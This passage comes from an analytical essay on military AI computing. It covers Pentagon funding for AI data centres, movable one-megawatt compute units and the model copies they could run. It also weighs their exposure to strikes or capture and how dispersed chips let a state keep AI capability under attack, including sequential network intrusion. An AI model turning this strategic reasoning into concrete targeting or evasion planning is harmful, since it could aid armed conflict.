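He also said the department would build on 640 million acres of its own land. That is roughly the area of all federal land in the United States, and the military controls only a small part of it, though its bases still have plenty of room. The Army received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas and is going ahead with data centres, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). They will probably take years to finish.

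The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal in fiscal 2027 (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The request covers secure data centres, AI supercomputers, chips, and an investment fund for energy, manufacturing, communications and logistics. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the whole sum would buy at most 590 megawatts, a little over half the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. That is enough for about 270,000 B200s, far more than the language models in the Iran war seem to have needed.

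Congress had not settled the budget by autumn. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a $1.1 trillion defence bill, 34 to 27, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The administration wants another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The committee called this "risky and uncoordinated". By August three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had finished their versions, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

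The Senate's appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the money requested as one-time spending into the regular budget, which would protect those programmes if reconciliation failed, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the reconciliation package the department "won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. The defence secretary was still pushing for the package as the November elections approached. It is therefore unclear how much of the $29.5 billion Congress will provide, and when.

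### What a movable unit could run

A 1-megawatt unit could hold about 460 B200s, or roughly 600 of the older H100s or H800s, which draw less power. The table uses the earlier counts of copies per chip and the B200's power draw for the B300 and GB300. Those two chips probably need somewhat more power, so the figures in the last three rows are a little high.

| Work | Chips in the unit | Copies at once |
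|---|---|---|
| Chat on DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 600 H800s | 25,000 |
| Coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter texts | 460 GB300s | 22,000 |
| Busy coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, long texts | 460 B300s | 2,800 |
| Busy coding agents on Kimi K3, long texts | 460 B300s | 240 |

At the processing rates of DeepSeek's chat service, the unit with 600 H800s could process 3 to 13 times as many tokens a day as Maven's users did at their peak. The range depends on whether the Pentagon's count includes input tokens. A much larger model would use up that margin, but for ordinary staff work, one unit could serve a very large headquarters with no outside connection.

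A one-megawatt unit would also be a target, because it gives off as much heat as 500 electric heaters, which an infrared sensor can spot, and needs generators and fuel trucks nearby. Stanley says the units will be easy to move and replace, but at $50 million per megawatt, replacing 20 of them would cost $1 billion, so the Pentagon would probably want smaller ones where it expects losses. He also mentions backpack units, but a person can carry only enough computing hardware and batteries to run a small model.

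An enemy might capture a unit instead of destroying it. A state that runs an open-weight model loses only the hardware, but if the unit holds the weights of a secret American model, the enemy could gain a better model than it could download. Encryption and software that erases the weights would reduce the risk, but a company might still refuse to let its best model leave a guarded building.

### What the survivors can still do

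The United States has far more chips than an enemy could destroy with conventional weapons. If it lost 99% of its 17 million H100-equivalents, it would have 170,000 left, and most of them are out of reach of the drones that hit the Gulf. Classified work is more exposed because it can move only to sites that the Pentagon has already approved. If there are few of those sites, an enemy could do serious harm by hitting a handful of buildings. A rich state gets the full benefit of dispersal only if it approves and connects many more sites than it needs.

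A poorer state can manage with much less. Suppose it spreads 1,000 chips over 125 places, one node in each, and an enemy destroys 90% of the nodes. About 12 nodes survive, or roughly 100 chips. They could still summarise 100,000 reports a day, even if they worked several times less efficiently than DeepSeek's large groups of chips. They could also try to break into networks one after another. The state could no longer watch thousands of drone feeds with a large model or guard hundreds of networks at once, but its drones with on-board chips would keep flying.

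Each node is hard to find. With cooling, a server of eight H100s draws about 15 kilowatts, so it fits in an office basement or a van and can run on a generator that burns about 100 litres of diesel a day. If a state has only 12 nodes, and each has an 80% chance of being found and destroyed, there is still a 93% chance that at least one survives, and that node could run Kimi K2.5.

Losses matter more as a war goes on. The United States can replace a destroyed node from its companies' data centres within days, if officials approve. A state under sanctions may have to wait for smuggled replacements. If it starts with 125 nodes and loses five a week without replacing any, it will have none left after six months.
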